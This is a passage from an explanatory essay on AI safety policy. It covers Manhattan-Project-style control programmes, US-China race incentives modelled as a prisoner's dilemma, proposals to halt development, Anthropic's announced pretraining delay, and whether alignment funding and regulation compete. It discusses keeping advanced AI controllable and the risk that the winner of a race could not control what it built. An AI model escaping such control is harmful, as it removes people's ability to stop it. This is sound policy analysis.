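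The third reply is stronger than Großmann allows if the aim is control. People don't have to foresee every catastrophe to benefit from being able to stop a system when one begins, and "stop" means much the same from one decade to the next. His point about groups is harder to answer, because switching off one agent does little if thousands of others carry on. Großmann doesn't dismiss alignment research, but he wants money to go now to making institutions more resilient, because waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people already need. Few of the proposals for a Manhattan-scale programme set aside money for this resilience work.

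### How a safety programme can become a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter, objected within days. Its president, Max Tegmark, called an AGI race "a suicide race", because nobody knows how to control what the winner would build.

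The US government has since adopted the comparison. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by Wright's department: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Anyone who asks the government for a Manhattan Project on control is borrowing a phrase that officials already use for a contest with China.

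Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful because it draws attention to how much power a few people hold. A US president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. She thinks the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people like such analogies because the stories end well: the nuclear arms race was dangerous, but governments managed it. He adds in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) that private companies developed advanced AI, whereas a government created the bomb.

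The original Manhattan Project is also a warning that such a project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. Leo Szilard and other scientists supported it because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued. In July, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb unless Japan first refused to surrender. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

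A control programme could drift the same way, since its hardware and much of its research would also help build stronger AI. A foreign government would struggle to tell from outside whether such a programme was building stronger AI, and might speed up its own work as a precaution. Byrd wants an international body to control any crash project, which would reduce that suspicion.

Research that made control reliable could give countries more reason to race. Tegmark's argument against racing is that the winner couldn't control the AI it built. If it could, the first country to build advanced AI might gain an advantage over the others.

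Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the incentives as a game between two countries. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of haste. That strengthens the case for an agreement, but a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since 1 is more than 0. The incentive reverses only if a mutual race scores below 0, making it worse than letting the rival win. They raise that possibility, with human extinction as the example, but base their case instead on how each country's choice affects the other's, so that offers to cooperate and threats of retaliation can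 both change the outcome.

### Proposals to halt or delay development

MIRI wants to end the race. Großmann quotes the institute as writing that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to track AI chips and ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times as many.

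In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would prohibit superintelligence and any system with certain traits that the bill treats as early signs of it, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the list of traits is too broad. Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

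Amodei wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes developers can build it safely. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. He calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

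Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how long this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that their model's median estimate is two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The six weeks produce a delay of only a few days because the company's other research continues.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group modelled the effect of a waiting period on two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

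| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 for the first two milestones) | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

All these figures come from versions of one model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they aren't independent evidence. But they suggest that the measures would gain little time compared with Amodei's goal of "an extra year or two". Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to a driver in fog slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

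However, the length of the delay is a poor way to judge whether the pause served the purpose Anthropic gave for it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that include alignment. A lasting move of that size would be a large addition to a field with only about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025. Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause changed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

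Companies face a version of the same prisoner's dilemma, as Axios noted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. The signatories say the world lacks the technical and political tools for a slowdown, and they don't ask for one now. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that a slowdown has to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, which need to use the extra time to put serious controls in place.

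Lifland would go much further. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any US lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan accounts for Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but it depends on the United States knowing how far ahead it is.

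### Whether funding and limits compete

Samuel Hammond proposed his Manhattan Project for safety partly because he thought a worldwide halt was implausible. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, makes a similar case in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025). Fox argues that politicians won't pass costly safety rules while the issue gets little public attention and countries fear falling behind. Research funding, Fox says, is easier to agree on because it restricts nobody and every country wants to prevent cyberattacks and engineered pandemics.

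Fox proposes a Global Alignment Fund, to which eleven countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for them, would add 1% of their government research budgets. On Fox's assumptions, the fund would raise roughly $3.6 billion a year, about nine times the $400 million that Fox took as the upper limit on world spending at the time. That $3.6 billion is less than 3% of the cost of a Manhattan-scale programme.

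Fox doesn't assume that alignment is solvable. If a major effort failed, policymakers would learn something important, which is a good reason to fund research, but the lesson might not be clear. Failure could mean that the problem is impossible, that researchers chose the wrong approaches, or that they needed another five years, and the programme's managers would have an incentive to favour the last explanation. Fox was writing in March 2025, when he could describe the public as "asleep on AI". Since then, proposals to limit development have at least reached Congress.

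Those who favour racing argue that a slowdown would do little for safety, because alignment researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, so slower progress in AI would also slow alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing shortens the time researchers have with each model. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use models at each level of capability before better ones replace them. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and better models can speed them up only a little.

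Much safety research is useless unless somebody can act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a picture from Joe Carlsmith in which safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while other research raises the level it has built. Tests show when the level built is about to exceed the safe level. If competition prevents the developer from stopping then, the tests achieve very little. A programme that spent billions on audits and monitoring would therefore be worth more with limits on building in place.

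*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* compares the value of money and time. It roughly assumes that progress is proportional to *T* × √*N*, where *T* is the time available and *N* is the number of trained researchers. The square root is only a guess. Doubling the time would double progress and might also double the number of researchers, for a total gain of about 2.8 times. Without extra time, the same gain would take eight times as many researchers. The post still favours asking for money as well, on the guess that a ten-year delay would cost AI companies about $5 trillion, while eight times the funding then available was only $1.6 billion a year. Funding has since reached roughly that level, and another eightfold increase would cost about $14 billion a year.

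Time and money can also substitute for each other. Suppose alignment would take ten years at today's level of effort, 20% of the work must be done in sequence, and superintelligence is two and a half years away. With ten times the effort, at about $17 billion a year, researchers would finish in 2.8 years, nearly four months too late. They could finish in time if the effort rose to 75 times today's, at about $130 billion a year, or if superintelligence arrived 126 days later, which is the delay Gould and Bostock estimate a 60-day waiting period would cause. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a modest delay could save a lot of money when research is nearly ready, though it would do little if alignment were still decades away.

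Some limits would barely affect safety research. Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using its newest model to make later models more capable, but researchers could use that model for alignment work from the first day. MIRI's much lower ceiling on training would prevent researchers from studying stronger models, although they could keep working with existing ones if the treaty allowed it.

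A halt "until the alignment problem has been solved" also needs research, because somebody has to solve the problem and recognise the solution. Without that research, the halt would have to last indefinitely, and every government capable of building a superintelligence would have to keep choosing not to. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* doubts that a halt could last that long, since poor countries can now make things that only the richest could make a century ago.
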